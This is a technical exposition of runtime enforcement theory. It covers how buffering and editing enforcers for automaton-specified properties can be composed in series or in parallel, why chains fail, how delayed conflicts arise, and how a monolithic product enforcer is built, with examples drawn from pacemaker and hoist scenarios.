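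Sarwar and colleagues avoid false inputs because their enforcer observes the inputs but corrects only the outputs. In general, such an enforcer has to pass the stricter enforceability test described earlier.

### Blocking inputs instead of changing them

Aceto and colleagues treat inputs and outputs differently. In their model, a system sends and receives messages through named ports. A monitor can disable an output by suppressing it, and can disable an input by hiding the port so that the environment cannot deliver the message. For example, after a server receives a request on a port, the monitor can hide that port until the server has answered. If the server is stuck waiting for another message, the monitor can give it a default value to let it continue. Aceto and colleagues proved that disabling actions is enough to enforce every property in a safety fragment of a standard logic for such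 systems.

The logic also allows a condition on an input to restrict the port but not the value, because the receiving system does not control what the environment sends. For example, a designer could not write "the sensed position is at most 10" as a rule on inputs, but could write a rule on the drive command that refers to the sensed position.

Aceto and colleagues consider Pinisetty and colleagues' approach restrictive because it applies only to synchronous systems and allows only replacement. But hiding a port would not solve the problem in a synchronous program, which reads every input in every tick. A missing signal reads as 0, so blocking B has the same effect as changing it from 1 to 0. A heart also cannot postpone a beat until the port reopens. Disabling inputs works better when the sender can wait. Even then, a default value is an input the environment never sent, so the objection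 to false inputs applies to it too.

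## Combining enforcers that may hold events back

Buffering enforcers are easier to combine than editing enforcers because they have no edits to choose, so the property and the input fully determine what each one releases. *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* uses this to show when several connected buffering enforcers behave exactly like one enforcer built for all the properties.

### What a buffering enforcer releases

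Buffering enforcers work on a one-way stream from a sender to a receiver, so an event here is a single symbol, such as a letter that a program writes to a file. The enforcer E for a property φ releases the longest prefix of its input σ that satisfies φ, or the empty sequence ε if no prefix does.

In 2016, Pinisetty, Preoteasa and colleagues, in *Predictive Runtime Enforcement*, defined this enforcer using two sequences: the events it has released, r, and the events it is holding, h. Both start empty. When an event a arrives, there are two cases:

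- If r · h · a satisfies φ, the enforcer releases everything it holds, followed by a, and h becomes empty.
- Otherwise, the enforcer adds a to the end of h and releases nothing.

One of their examples is a file format that follows the earlier rule about exclamation marks, except that a question mark may also end the string, and neither mark may occur before the end. If the program writes ab!c, the enforcer proceeds as follows.

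| Event | Released so far (r) | Held (h) |
|---|---|---|
| a | ε | a |
| b | ε | ab |
| ! | ab! | ε |
| c | ab! | c |

No continuation of ab!c has the right format, so the enforcer holds c and everything after it forever.

The events a buffering enforcer has released and those it still holds together always equal the input. Unlike an editing enforcer, it can therefore run the automaton for φ directly on the input and check after each event whether the automaton is in an accepting location.

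Soundness and transparency also take a different form from the one for editing enforcers:

- Soundness: if E(σ) ≠ ε, then E(σ) ⊨ φ.
- Transparency: E(σ) ≼ σ, and if σ ⊨ φ, then E(σ) = σ.

Monotonicity stays the same, but instantaneity no longer applies. Soundness now has an exception for the empty output because the enforcer may have to wait before it can release anything. In the file example, the empty string does not have the right format, but the enforcer cannot release anything else until a closing mark arrives.

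Only one function meets these requirements, so any two buffering enforcers for the same property behave identically. Suppose some prefix of σ satisfies φ, and let p be the longest one. By transparency, E(p) = p, so by monotonicity E(σ) starts with p. E(σ) is also a prefix of σ. It can't be longer than p, because by soundness it would then satisfy φ, and p is the longest prefix that does. So E(σ) = p. If no prefix of σ satisfies φ, then E(σ) = ε by soundness.

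### Three ways to connect two enforcers

Let E₁ and E₂ be the buffering enforcers for φ₁ and φ₂. A combination of them is correct if it always releases the longest prefix of the input that satisfies both properties, as the monolithic enforcer would. *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* examines one serial scheme and two parallel ones.

- Serial composition passes the output of E₁ to E₂ and releases E₂(E₁(σ)).
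- Merging gives both enforcers the same input and releases the part that their outputs share. Both outputs are prefixes of σ, so this is the shorter of the two.
- Joint release also gives both enforcers the same input, but it releases that input only when both enforcers pass it whole, so that E₁(σ) = E₂(σ) = σ. Until then, the output stays as it was.

Suppose the only letter is a, so each sequence is determined by its length. φ₁ requires the length to be even and φ₂ requires it to be a multiple of three, so the empty sequence satisfies both. The table gives the number of letters each arrangement has released after receiving one to six letters.

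| Letters received | E₁ alone (even) | E₂ alone (multiple of three) | Chain, E₁ first | Chain, E₂ first | Merging | Joint release | Monolithic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

On the input aaaa, E₁ passes all four letters because four is even. E₂ then releases aaa and holds the last letter, which breaks the first property because three is odd. In the reverse order, E₂ releases aaa and E₁ cuts it to aa, which breaks the second property because two is not a multiple of three. Merging also releases aaa. Only joint release matches the monolithic enforcer in every row.

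Both enforcers in the chain work correctly, but E₂ may cut the sequence wherever the result satisfies its own property, and the shorter sequence may no longer satisfy φ₁. The error is gone by the sixth letter, when all the arrangements give the same output, so a test that compared only the final outputs for this input would miss it.

### Comparing outputs by length

The theorems depend on every output being a prefix of the same input. Of two such prefixes, the shorter is always a prefix of the longer, so an output's length identifies it. For a given input, a property can then be represented by the set of lengths of the prefixes that satisfy it. For the input aaaa, this set is {0, 2, 4} for "even" and {0, 3} for "multiple of three".

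Call these sets S₁ and S₂. Each scheme then has a short description, in which an arrangement releases nothing if the set it chooses from is empty:

- An enforcer on its own releases up to the largest number in its set.
- The monolithic enforcer releases up to the largest number that is in both sets.
- A chain with E₁ first takes the largest number in S₁, and then the largest number in S₂ that does not exceed it.
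- Merging takes the largest number in each set and releases up to the smaller of the two.

On aaaa, the only number in both sets is 0. The chain takes 4 from S₁ and then 3 from S₂, while merging compares 4 with 3. Both give 3 without checking whether it belongs to S₁.

### When chains and merging work

Chaining and merging enforcers give correct results if the sets have a suitable shape. Since a safety property allows every prefix of an allowed sequence, its set starts at 0 and has no gaps, as in {0, 1, 2, 3}. Its enforcer passes events on until one would break the property and then releases nothing more.

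Conversely, once a sequence satisfies a co-safety property, every extension does too. "At least two letters" and "contains a b" are co-safety properties. On a given input, the set for a co-safety property is either empty or contains every number from some point up to the input's length. The enforcer holds all events until they satisfy the property, then releases them and passes on each later event immediately. "Even length" is neither safety nor co-safety, because each new letter can make it true or false again.

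The following table summarises the results. "Not in general" means that some pairs of this type fail, although others may work.

| Properties | Chain | Merging | Joint release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety properties | Works in either order | Works | Works |
| Two co-safety properties | Works in either order | Works | Works |
| A safety property and any regular property | Works with the safety property first | Not in general | Works |
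| Any two regular properties | Not in general | Not in general | Works |

The proof for a safety property followed by any regular property is short in terms of lengths. Let k be the largest number in S₁. Since φ₁ is a safety property, S₁ contains every number from 0 to k. The numbers in both sets are therefore the numbers in S₂ that are at most k. E₂ picks the largest of these, and so does the monolithic enforcer.

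The order matters, as "at most three letters" and "even length" show on the input aaaa. The first is a safety property. If its enforcer comes first, it releases aaa, and the enforcer for "even length" cuts this to aa, which satisfies both properties. In the reverse order, the enforcer for "even length" passes all four letters and the other enforcer cuts them to aaa, which has an odd length. (The published proof of this theorem lists both orders as equal in its induction hypothesis. This appears to be a slip, since the theorem covers only one order and the rest of the proof uses only that one.)

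Enforcers for two co-safety properties can be chained in either order because each releases either its whole input or nothing. If the input satisfies both properties, both enforcers release all of it. If the input violates one property, so does every prefix of it, and the enforcer for that property releases nothing, whether it comes first or second. A monolithic enforcer for both properties gives the same result because the conjunction of two co-safety properties is itself a co-safety property.

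Merging works for two safety properties because each property's set of allowed prefix lengths starts at 0 and has no gaps, so the smaller of the two maximum lengths is in both sets. It can fail for one safety property and one co-safety property. Suppose the rules are "at most three letters" and "contains a b", and the input is aaab. The first enforcer releases aaa and the second releases aaab. Merging keeps aaa, which contains no b, although the correct output is empty. A chain with the safety property first correctly outputs nothing, because the enforcer for "contains a b" receives aaa and holds it.

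The same reasoning also applies when an enforcer for any regular property is followed by one for a co-safety property, a case the paper's theorems do not cover. The co-safety enforcer releases either the first enforcer's entire output, which still satisfies the first property, or nothing. When it releases nothing, no prefix of the input satisfies both properties, so the empty output is correct.

These results imply that a longer chain should start with the enforcers for safety properties and end with those for co-safety properties, with each group in any order. At most one enforcer whose property is neither can go between them. For example, a chain could enforce "at most seven letters", then "even length", then "at least three letters". Given nine letters, the three enforcers output seven, six and six letters in turn. Given three letters, they output three, two and none.

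Under this rule, a designer can put an enforcer for a new safety property at the front of an existing chain, or one for a new co-safety property at the end, without changing the others. But adding a second property that is neither safety nor co-safety can break the chain, as happens with "even" and "multiple of three".

The results for pairs of safety properties are the least surprising, because their enforcers behave like Schneider's halting mechanisms, which can run together. The theorems add most for properties that require the enforcer to wait.

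### Why joint release works for every regular property

The 2016 paper on compositional enforcement found that chains and parallel composition fail in general but work for certain classes of properties. The 2022 paper proved, by induction on the length of the input, that parallel composition with joint release is not limited to those classes.

For the empty input, joint release and the monolithic enforcer both release nothing. Suppose they agree on an input σ and one more event, a, arrives.

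1. Suppose σ · a satisfies both properties. By transparency, each enforcer passes σ · a whole, so joint release does too. The monolithic enforcer also releases σ · a, because σ · a satisfies the conjunction.
2. Suppose σ · a fails at least one property. The enforcer for that property holds a, so it does not pass the input whole, and joint release keeps its earlier output. The monolithic enforcer also keeps its earlier output, because σ · a fails the conjunction. The two earlier outputs are equal by assumption.

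The proof doesn't require the properties to be regular. Regularity only ensures that a finite automaton can decide whether each property currently holds. The proof also extends directly to more than two properties if the combination waits until every enforcer passes the whole input.

Joint release depends only on whether each enforcer would pass the whole input, which is one bit of information per event, and not on where the enforcer would cut the input. A designer could therefore replace the separate enforcers with their automata and a single shared buffer, and release the buffer's contents whenever all the automata are in accepting locations. This amounts to running the monolithic enforcer's product automaton without building it, since the program stores only the current location of each component.

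### Why knowing the first property does not help

Chains fail for some pairs, which raises the question of whether a better second enforcer could fix them. In a chain, E₂ receives only the output of E₁, so a designer could build E₂ to take φ₁ into account.

The predictive enforcers of Pinisetty, Preoteasa and colleagues use this kind of knowledge. Each has a second property, ψ, that describes the inputs it may receive. It releases a sequence that does not yet satisfy φ if every continuation that ψ permits will eventually satisfy φ. In the file example, suppose the program always writes three letters and then an exclamation mark. An ordinary enforcer holds the letters until the mark arrives, but a predictive enforcer releases each letter at once because the mark is certain to follow.

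In a chain, φ₁ takes the place of ψ. But *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* proves that, for any two regular properties, the predictive enforcer and the ordinary E₂ release the same sequence when given E₁'s output.

This is because E₁ has already held the events back. Suppose φ₁ requires a multiple of six letters and φ₂ an even number. E₁ holds five letters, then releases all six when the sixth arrives. A predictive enforcer for φ₂ can release the first letter immediately, since another must follow. An ordinary enforcer holds the first letter until it receives the second, but the second is in the same batch, so both enforcers have released all six letters by the end of the batch.

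The same holds in general. If the predictive enforcer releases events early in the middle of a batch, φ₂ must become true by the end of the batch, because the complete batch is one of the continuations that φ₁ permits. The ordinary enforcer then releases the same events. At the end of a batch, the sequence already satisfies φ₁ and the input might stop there, so the predictive enforcer's test reduces to whether the sequence satisfies φ₂ now.

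Prediction therefore does not fix the chain for "even" and "multiple of three". Even if the second enforcer is built to take into account that a complete input can have four letters but not three, the length of its own output still only has to be a multiple of three, so it releases aaa as before. Building a predictive enforcer also requires both properties, so the designer would lose the advantage of constructing each enforcer separately and gain nothing.

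### What composition saves

*Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* (2022) describes an implementation of its framework and compares composed enforcers with monolithic ones. It reports that composition had both performance advantages and disadvantages in the experiments. The definitions indicate where some of these should arise.

Composition avoids the exponential growth of a monolithic automaton. Simplifying the product cannot always prevent this growth. For example, if five properties require the length to be a multiple of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 respectively, their automata have 28 locations in total, but any automaton for the conjunction needs 2,310, one for each remainder modulo 2,310.

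Joint release does more work per event than a monolithic enforcer. In this example, it looks up five transitions for each event instead of one, although it can do so in parallel. A chain's work is spread less evenly across events. If E₁ holds a thousand events and then releases them together, E₂ has to process all thousand before the receiver gets the result.

Composition does not reduce the number of events that the system has to hold. In the example with five properties, each enforcer on its own holds at most ten events, but any correct combination has to hold up to 2,309. The conjunction of the properties requires this, so the monolithic enforcer has the same problem. If the designer connects complete enforcers instead of sharing one buffer, the combination may also store several copies of the same events.

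Longer waits can be a problem when later events depend on earlier ones. Pinisetty, Preoteasa and colleagues give the example of a rule that every request must be followed by an acknowledgement. An enforcer that holds the request until the acknowledgement arrives may wait forever, because nobody acknowledges a request they have not received. The composition theorems compare outputs for a fixed input, so they do not rule out such a deadlock. Even a correct combination of two enforcers that each hold events only briefly may hold them long enough to stop the system.

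A designer can also build one enforcer that applies different rules to different properties. In *Property Grouping and Context-Aware Runtime Enforcement*, Shankar, Pinisetty and Jéron sort the properties into categories and generate an enforcer that follows the enforcement rules of each category.

### Limited memory and dropped events

The theorems assume that an enforcer can hold any number of events. A real enforcer has finite memory, and a program may write more letters than the enforcer can hold before the closing mark arrives. *Bounded Compositional Runtime Enforcement* (Shankar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2025) studies chains of enforcers with this limit. These enforcers may hold events temporarily, and may drop events if the property could otherwise never be satisfied. For properties that a chain cannot enforce directly, the paper gives conditions on the automata under which certain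 groups can still be enforced in series.

The earlier results no longer hold if an enforcer may drop single events, even for two safety properties. Suppose φ₁ requires every b to come directly after an a, and φ₂ allows at most one a. E₁ passes the whole input abab. If E₂ may drop single events, it removes the second a and releases abb, which violates φ₁ because the last b follows another b. A buffering enforcer for φ₂ would release only ab, which satisfies both properties, and hold the rest.

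The output abb is not a prefix of abab, so its length no longer determines its contents. Although φ₁ is a safety property, this guarantees only that φ₁ still holds when an enforcer removes events from the end.

*Serial Compositional Runtime Enforcement of Safety Timed Properties* (2023) shows that even enforcers for safety properties cannot always be composed in series when the properties refer to time. Output length cannot be used to compare editing enforcers, because every output is as long as its input.

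## How combinations of editing enforcers go wrong

The theorems in *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* depend on every buffering enforcer releasing a prefix of the same input, so that two outputs can be compared by length alone. This comparison does not work for rewritten events. Suppose a program emits 11, where the two bits are its outputs R and G, in that order. One enforcer may replace 11 with 10, and another with 01. Both results are one event long, but neither is a prefix of the other. Their longest shared prefix is empty, so merging would release nothing, which violates instantaneity. Joint release would hold the event until both enforcers pass it, but an editing enforcer cannot delay events.

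The problem remains even if the theory is restricted to safety properties, because replacing an event can break a safety property that the original run satisfied, whereas cutting the run short cannot. The examples below all use safety properties, although these are the easiest case for buffering enforcers. They are derived from the definitions of Pinisetty and colleagues, not taken from a published paper.

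### What a chain still guarantees

In a chain of two editing enforcers, E₁ and E₂, each tick starts with E₁ editing the input and E₂ editing the result. The program then runs once, E₁ edits the output, and E₂ edits that result. Each enforcer follows the published loop, so it chooses its next location based on the event that it itself passed on.

This chain releases one event per tick and never takes an event back. Its output always satisfies the property of E₂, because nothing changes an event after E₂ has passed it on. If a run already satisfies both properties, the chain leaves it unchanged, because E₁ passes it on as is and E₂ then does the same.

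The chain can therefore break only E₁'s property, and only in a run that one of the enforcers has edited. Tests with a well-behaved program will not reveal the failure. E₁'s log will not reveal it either, because the events E₁ passed on satisfy its property. To detect the failure, the designer needs a separate monitor for each property, and the monitors must read the events that leave the chain.

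The pacemaker case study of Pinisetty and colleagues would not have exposed these problems even if it had used one enforcer per rule. One of its rules concerns only inputs and the other only outputs, so neither enforcer would have changed a signal that appears in the other rule.

### A later edit undoes an earlier one

Consider two rules for the outputs R and G:

- "Never both" allows 00, 10 and 01.
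- "At least one" allows 10, 01 and 11.

The outputs 10 and 01 satisfy both rules. Suppose the enforcer for "never both" replaces 11 with 00, and the enforcer for "at least one" replaces 00 with 11. Each enforcer meets all five requirements on its own, since the published algorithm permits any choice from the allowed set. If the program emits 11, both orders of the chain fail:

- With "never both" first, its enforcer changes 11 to 00, and the other changes 00 back to 11. The output breaks "never both".
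- With "at least one" first, its enforcer passes 11, and the other changes it to 00. The output breaks "at least one".

In the first run, two enforcers edit the same signals in the same tick, and the event leaves the chain unchanged. In the second run, only one enforcer makes an edit, and the edited output violates a rule that the program's original output satisfied.

A designer could easily end up with such replacements. When a policy specifies no correction, PRETgroup's tool selects a safe transition and edits the signals to fit it, and the result is labelled a guess in the tool's messages. If the designer compiles each policy separately, the tool can select only from that policy's transitions.

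Random edits make the failure intermittent. Assume that each enforcer chooses among its three allowed outputs with equal probability, and that "never both" comes first. When the program emits 11, the chain fails only if the first enforcer picks 00 and the second then picks 11, which happens one time in nine. When the program emits 00, the first enforcer passes it unchanged, and the chain fails if the second picks 11, which happens one time in three.

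Choosing the nearest safe event instead, which Roop calls a minimum-distance edit, fixes the example above. The enforcer for "never both" now replaces 11 with 10 or 01, and the enforcer for "at least one" replaces 00 with 10 or 01. Since 10 and 01 each satisfy both rules, the chain works in either order.

Nearest-event edits do not work for every pair of rules. For example, the rule paired with "never both" could instead be "equal", which requires R and G to have the same value and so allows 00 and 11. Only 00 satisfies both rules, so the chain should always release 00. If the program emits 10, the enforcer for "equal" could replace it with either 00 or 11, because each is one change away. The table shows what the chain releases in each case, assuming that the enforcer for "never both" replaces 11 with 10.

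| Program emits | "Never both" first, tie goes to 00 | "Equal" first, tie goes to 00 | "Never both" first, tie goes to 11 | "Equal" first, tie goes to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 10 | 00 | 00 | 11 | 10 |
| 01 | 00 | 00 | 11 | 10 |
| 11 | 00 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

Only one of the four arrangements is correct for every output of the program. Breaking ties in favour of 00 is not enough by itself. If "equal" comes first, its enforcer passes 11, and the enforcer for "never both" then outputs 10 because 00 is two changes away.

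Nearest-event edits can also fail in both orders even without ties. Suppose a hoist has two motors and a brake, and the program outputs one bit for each, in that order. One rule requires the second motor to stay off. The other allows only 110 (both motors on, brake off) and 001 (both motors off, brake on). The program emits 110.

- If the motor rule comes first, the nearest allowed output is 100. From there, the other enforcer can reach 110 with one change or 001 with two, so it chooses 110 and switches the second motor back on.
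- If the motor rule comes second, the other enforcer passes 110. The enforcer for the motor rule then changes it to 100, which leaves one motor running alone with the brake off.

The only output that satisfies both rules is 001, which differs from the program's output in all three bits. Each enforcer can satisfy its own rule with a nearer output, so neither chooses 001. Sending the event through the chain repeatedly does not help, because the event alternates between 110 and 100 forever.

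### Why merging the answers does not work

Parallel composition does not require an order for the enforcers, since both receive the original event. But it needs a rule for merging their outputs, and no rule that uses only the event and the two outputs can work for every pair of properties.

To see this, suppose the program emits 11 and the enforcer for "never both" answers 10. The enforcers for "at least one" and "equal" would both answer 11, because 11 satisfies their rules. A merging rule therefore receives the same event and the same two answers in both of these cases:

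- If the rules are "never both" and "at least one", the correct result is 10 or 01.
- If the rules are "never both" and "equal", the correct result is 00.

No single result is correct in both cases. The designer could write a merging rule for each pair of properties, but that would mean working out the conjunction by hand. Buffering enforcers need to share only one bit each for joint release, but editing enforcers have to share more than the event each would choose.

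A merge has gone wrong when the released event violates a property even though each enforcer's output satisfies its own. If the merging rule combines the outputs bit by bit, the result may be an event that neither enforcer produced.

### An input that has no common output

Better edits can prevent some of the failures above, but not if the enforcers accept an input for which no output is safe. Suppose a system has one input, A, and one output, R, so that an event is the pair (A, R). The rules are "if A then R" and "if A then not R".

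| Input A | Outputs allowed by "if A then R" | Outputs allowed by "if A then not R" | Outputs allowed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

Each enforcer lets A through because at least one output satisfies its own rule when A is present. If the enforcer for "if A then R" comes first, it ensures that R is on, and the other enforcer then switches R off. The chain releases (1, 0), whatever the program emitted. In the opposite order, it releases (1, 1).

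A monolithic enforcer would handle this correctly. The conjunction is enforceable, since (0, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy both rules, but its input projection does not allow A, so the enforcer would change A to 0 before the program ran.

The difference comes from how the projection works. For an input x, the two rules allow the output sets O₁(x) and O₂(x). The separate enforcers admit x if neither set is empty, while the monolithic enforcer admits x only if the sets have an output in common. The separate enforcers therefore admit every input that the monolithic enforcer admits, but the reverse is not true.

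Choosing different edits cannot prevent this failure, because transparency requires each enforcer to let A through. If the program outputs R in response to A, the event (1, 1) satisfies "if A then R", so that rule's enforcer must leave it unchanged. The enforcer must decide whether to let A through before it receives the program's output, so it must always do so. The same argument applies to the other rule with the event (1, 0).

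At run time, the chain violates the same rule in every tick that contains A, whatever the program emits, and no log records an edit to the input. Swapping the enforcers changes which rule the chain violates but not how often it fails.

Checking rules in pairs can miss a conflict among all of them. Suppose a system has outputs R and G and three rules: "if A then R or G", "if A then not R" and "if A then not G". When A is present, the first two rules are satisfied by turning on only G, the first and third by turning on only R, and the last two by turning on neither. No output satisfies all three. A designer could therefore run any two of these enforcers without a conflict and then cause one by adding the third.

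The monolithic enforcer's solution may not be what the designer wants either. If A is a measurement, correcting the rules is better than suppressing A.

### A conflict that appears in a later tick

Two rules can also conflict after a delay. Suppose one rule requires R to be on in the tick after A, and the other requires R to be off in that tick. Each rule's automaton starts in location q₀ and moves to q₁ after a tick with A. From q₁, the first automaton has safe events with R on, and the second has safe events with R off. Neither automaton has a blocking location, so each rule is enforceable on its own.

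The product automaton tracks both locations at once, and a run violates the conjunction as soon as it violates either rule. After a tick with A, the product is in (q₁, q₁). Every event from there leads to a violation, because switching R on breaks one rule and leaving it off breaks the other. This makes (q₁, q₁) a blocking location, so the conjunction of two enforceable properties may not be enforceable.

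If A arrives in tick 1, both enforcers pass it, as their own rules allow. In tick 2, one enforcer switches R on and the other switches it off. Unlike the conflict over a single tick's input and output, this one does not appear in the allowed sets for tick 1, because any output in that tick satisfies both rules. By tick 2 the conflict can no longer be avoided, because no event can satisfy both rules, whatever the input.

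The procedure for removing blocking locations would forbid A in every tick, as with the contradictory clauses earlier. If the rules applied ten ticks after A instead, the conflict would occur then, and the procedure would have to work backwards through every tick in between to reach the same result.

Rules that directly contradict each other are easy to notice, but delayed conflicts can also arise between rules that both look reasonable. Suppose A is a request and R an acknowledgement, and the rules are:

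- "Acknowledge": R must be on in the tick after A.
- "No repeats": R must not be on in two ticks in a row.

Each rule is enforceable on its own. But if A and R occur together in tick 1, "acknowledge" requires R in tick 2 and "no repeats" forbids it. Both enforcers pass the event (1, 1) in tick 1, and then no output in tick 2 is acceptable to both.

Here the repair is less drastic than deleting every request. Once the procedure has removed the blocking location, the product forbids A and R in the same tick. If A arrives when R is not required, the monolithic enforcer admits A and keeps R off until the next tick. If a second A arrives in the tick when R is required, the enforcer has to suppress it. Separate enforcers would lack the information to do either.

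Roop's published rules for a pacemaker can conflict in the same way. One rule requires a ventricular beat, sensed or paced, within a set time after an atrial beat. Another forbids a new ventricular beat for a set time after the last one. Suppose these times are 15 and 40 ticks, with a ventricular beat at tick 0 and an atrial beat at tick 10. The first rule requires another ventricular beat by tick 25, while the second forbids one until tick 40. An enforcer for the first rule would add a pacing pulse at tick 25, and an enforcer for the second would remove it. If the enforcers ran in the opposite order, the pulse would reach the heart too early.

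A delayed conflict appears as a violation in a tick where no event would have satisfied every rule. The cause lies in an earlier tick, possibly one in which no enforcer edited anything. A designer can find the conflict before the system runs by applying the enforceability test to the product automaton. Testing each automaton separately is no substitute, even though composition was meant to avoid building the product.

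### An enforcer loses track of the run

In the remaining kind of failure, every tick has a safe event, but an enforcer misses it because its record of the run is wrong. Each enforcer updates its location from the event it releases, but a later enforcer in a chain may change that event, and the earlier enforcer's location does not reflect the change.

Suppose a system has one output, R, and these two rules:

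- "No long silence": R must not be off for two ticks in a row.
- "Odd ticks off": R must be off in ticks 1, 3, 5 and so on.

The only run that satisfies both rules alternates between off and on forever, starting with off. The product has one safe output in each tick and no blocking location. In one case, the enforcer for "no long silence" comes first, and the program emits R in tick 1 and nothing after that.

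| Tick | Program emits | "No long silence" enforcer passes on | "Odd ticks off" enforcer releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In tick 1, the first enforcer passes R and records that R was on, but the second enforcer removes R. In tick 2, R is 0. The first enforcer passes the 0 because its record shows R off for only one tick, and the second passes it because tick 2 is even. R has now been off for two ticks in a row. In tick 3, the first enforcer switches R on, the second switches it off again, and the pattern repeats. The first enforcer's record is 1, 0, 1, 0, which satisfies its rule, but the environment never receives R. If R were a pacing pulse, the patient would get no pacing, even though the chain contains an enforcer against long pauses.

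The sign of this failure is a violation in a tick that no enforcer edited, even though a safe output existed. In tick 2, switching R on would have satisfied both rules. The first enforcer's record already differs from the released events in tick 1, so comparing the two reveals the cause.

Simple tests can miss this failure because it occurs only when the program's output changes at certain ticks. The result is correct if the program emits R in every tick, because the second enforcer removes it from the odd ticks. It is also correct if the program never emits R, because the first enforcer adds it in every even tick.

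Reversing the order fixes this example for every program. The enforcer for "odd ticks off" needs only the tick number, so later edits cannot make its record wrong. The enforcer for "no long silence" then works on the output the environment will receive. It adds R in an even tick if the program has not done so, and never needs to add R in an odd tick. But if both rules depended on earlier outputs, the first enforcer's record of those outputs could still be wrong, whichever order was used. Sending each enforcer the event that the chain finally released would correct the records, but it would not resolve conflicts within a tick.

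Order matters for similar reasons in controls on AI agents. In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, Besanson (2026) tested two correction steps for agents that order stock. One step replaces a faulty unit cost, and the other reduces the quantity to fit a budget. Swapping the steps changed the result at 86 of 243 test points because a budget check that used the faulty cost was not repeated after the cost was corrected.

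An enforcer can also lose track within a single tick, depending on how the enforcers are connected. The chains so far edit the output in the same order as the input. If a designer instead places one complete enforcer around another, the input passes through the outer enforcer first, but the output passes through it last. The inner enforcer then edits the input last and the outer one edits the output last, so neither controls the whole event.

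Suppose the input is B and the output is R. The outer enforcer's rule is that B and R are equal, and the inner enforcer's rule is that both are on in every tick. The event (1, 1) satisfies both rules. In one tick, B is absent:

1. The outer enforcer passes the input 0, since R could also be 0.
2. The inner enforcer changes the input to 1.
3. The program runs on 1 and emits R.
4. The inner enforcer passes R, because its record of the event is (1, 1).
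5. The outer enforcer still has 0 as the input, so it changes R to 0.

The program has received B and the environment has not received R, so the event is (1, 0), which breaks both rules. The outer enforcer recorded (0, 0) and the inner enforcer recorded (1, 1), and each record satisfies that enforcer's rule. Without the outer enforcer, the event would have been (1, 1). The inner enforcer's stricter rule already guaranteed the outer enforcer's rule, so adding the redundant outer enforcer caused a working system to violate both.

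## Combining editing enforcers so that every property holds

Editing enforcers can interfere with each other because each one chooses its edits using only its own automaton. A designer can prevent this by building one enforcer for the conjunction of the properties, by restricting the edits so that no enforcer can undo another's, or by having the enforcers share their sets of allowed events before choosing one. Pinisetty and colleagues discuss composition only for buffering enforcers, but their definitions and correctness theorem are enough to justify all three methods.

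### Building one enforcer for all the properties

A monolithic enforcer avoids interference because a single loop makes every edit. The designer builds it as follows.

1. Write each property as a safety automaton over the full set of signals. An automaton ignores the signals that its property does not mention.
2. Build the product automaton. Each of its locations is a combination of one location from every automaton, and each event moves all the components at once.
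3. Merge all combinations that contain a violating location into a single violating location, qᵥ, and discard the combinations that no run can reach.
4. Remove the blocking locations. If the removal procedure fails, the properties permit no endless run in common, and the designer has to change at least one of them.
5. Compare the allowed inputs before and after step 4, and decide whether losing the removed ones is acceptable.
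6. Choose a replacement for each unsafe input and output, and run the editing loop on the resulting automaton.

A run avoids qᵥ in the product exactly when it avoids the violating location in every separate automaton, so the product expresses the conjunction of the properties. After step 4 the product has no blocking location, so the loop meets all five requirements by the theorem of Pinisetty and colleagues.

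Two rules illustrate step 4, with events written as pairs (A, R). The rule "acknowledge" requires R to be on in the tick after A, and "no repeats" forbids R from being on in two ticks in a row. The automaton for "acknowledge" is in a₁ if the last tick contained A, and in a₀ otherwise. The automaton for "no repeats" is in n₁ if the last tick contained R, and in n₀ otherwise.

| Product location | Safe events before removal | Safe events after removal |
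|---|---|---|
| (a₀, n₀) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| (a₁, n₀) | (0, 1), (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (a₀, n₁) | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 0), (1, 0) |
| (a₁, n₁) | none | location removed |

Only (a₁, n₁) is blocking. Removing it makes (1, 1) unsafe everywhere, but each of the other three locations still has at least one safe event. In (a₁, n₀) the only safe event left is (0, 1), so the enforcer deletes any request that arrives in that tick. The designer would notice this in step 5.

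A designer may also remove blocking locations from each automaton before building the product. This makes the product smaller without changing the final result, but step 4 is still needed. Here each of the two automata passes the enforceability test on its own.

### What the product costs

For the earlier example of ten properties with four non-violating locations each, the product has up to 1,048,576 locations. An eleventh property of the same size would add four locations to the separate automata but could quadruple the number of locations in the product. The editing tables grow with the product, and with two Boolean inputs, the output table has up to four entries per location, or about 4.2 million for the ten properties.

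The running enforcer does not have to store the whole product. As with joint release, it needs only the separate automata and its current location in each to work out the safe events in every tick. Only step 4 needs the product, because whether a location is blocking depends on the combination. The exponential growth therefore mainly affects the analysis before deployment, and a designer can avoid it by showing in some other way that no combination is blocking.

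PRETgroup's tool has an experimental option called "product" for combining policies, with two pacemaker policies as the example.

### Properties with no signals in common

Separate enforcers can safely run in any order if each property depends only on its own group of signals, no signal belongs to two groups, and each enforcer edits only its own group. Under these conditions, they can also safely run in parallel if the merging rule takes each signal from the enforcer responsible for it.

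Each enforcer's property holds because it depends only on the signals in that enforcer's group, which no other enforcer changes. The values the enforcer passes on are therefore final, and its record of them is correct. Editing an input may change how the program responds, but each enforcer is sound for every possible response. The combination is also transparent, because no enforcer edits an event that satisfies all the properties. Delayed conflicts cannot arise, because if each property has safe values for its own group, those values together form one event that is safe for all of them.

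The pacemaker case study by Pinisetty and colleagues meets this condition. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) uses a similar condition for monitors that restrict AI agents. If the monitors observe disjoint sets of events and each enforces a safety property, together they enforce all the properties. The paper gives the complexity of verification as polynomial in this case and exponential in general.

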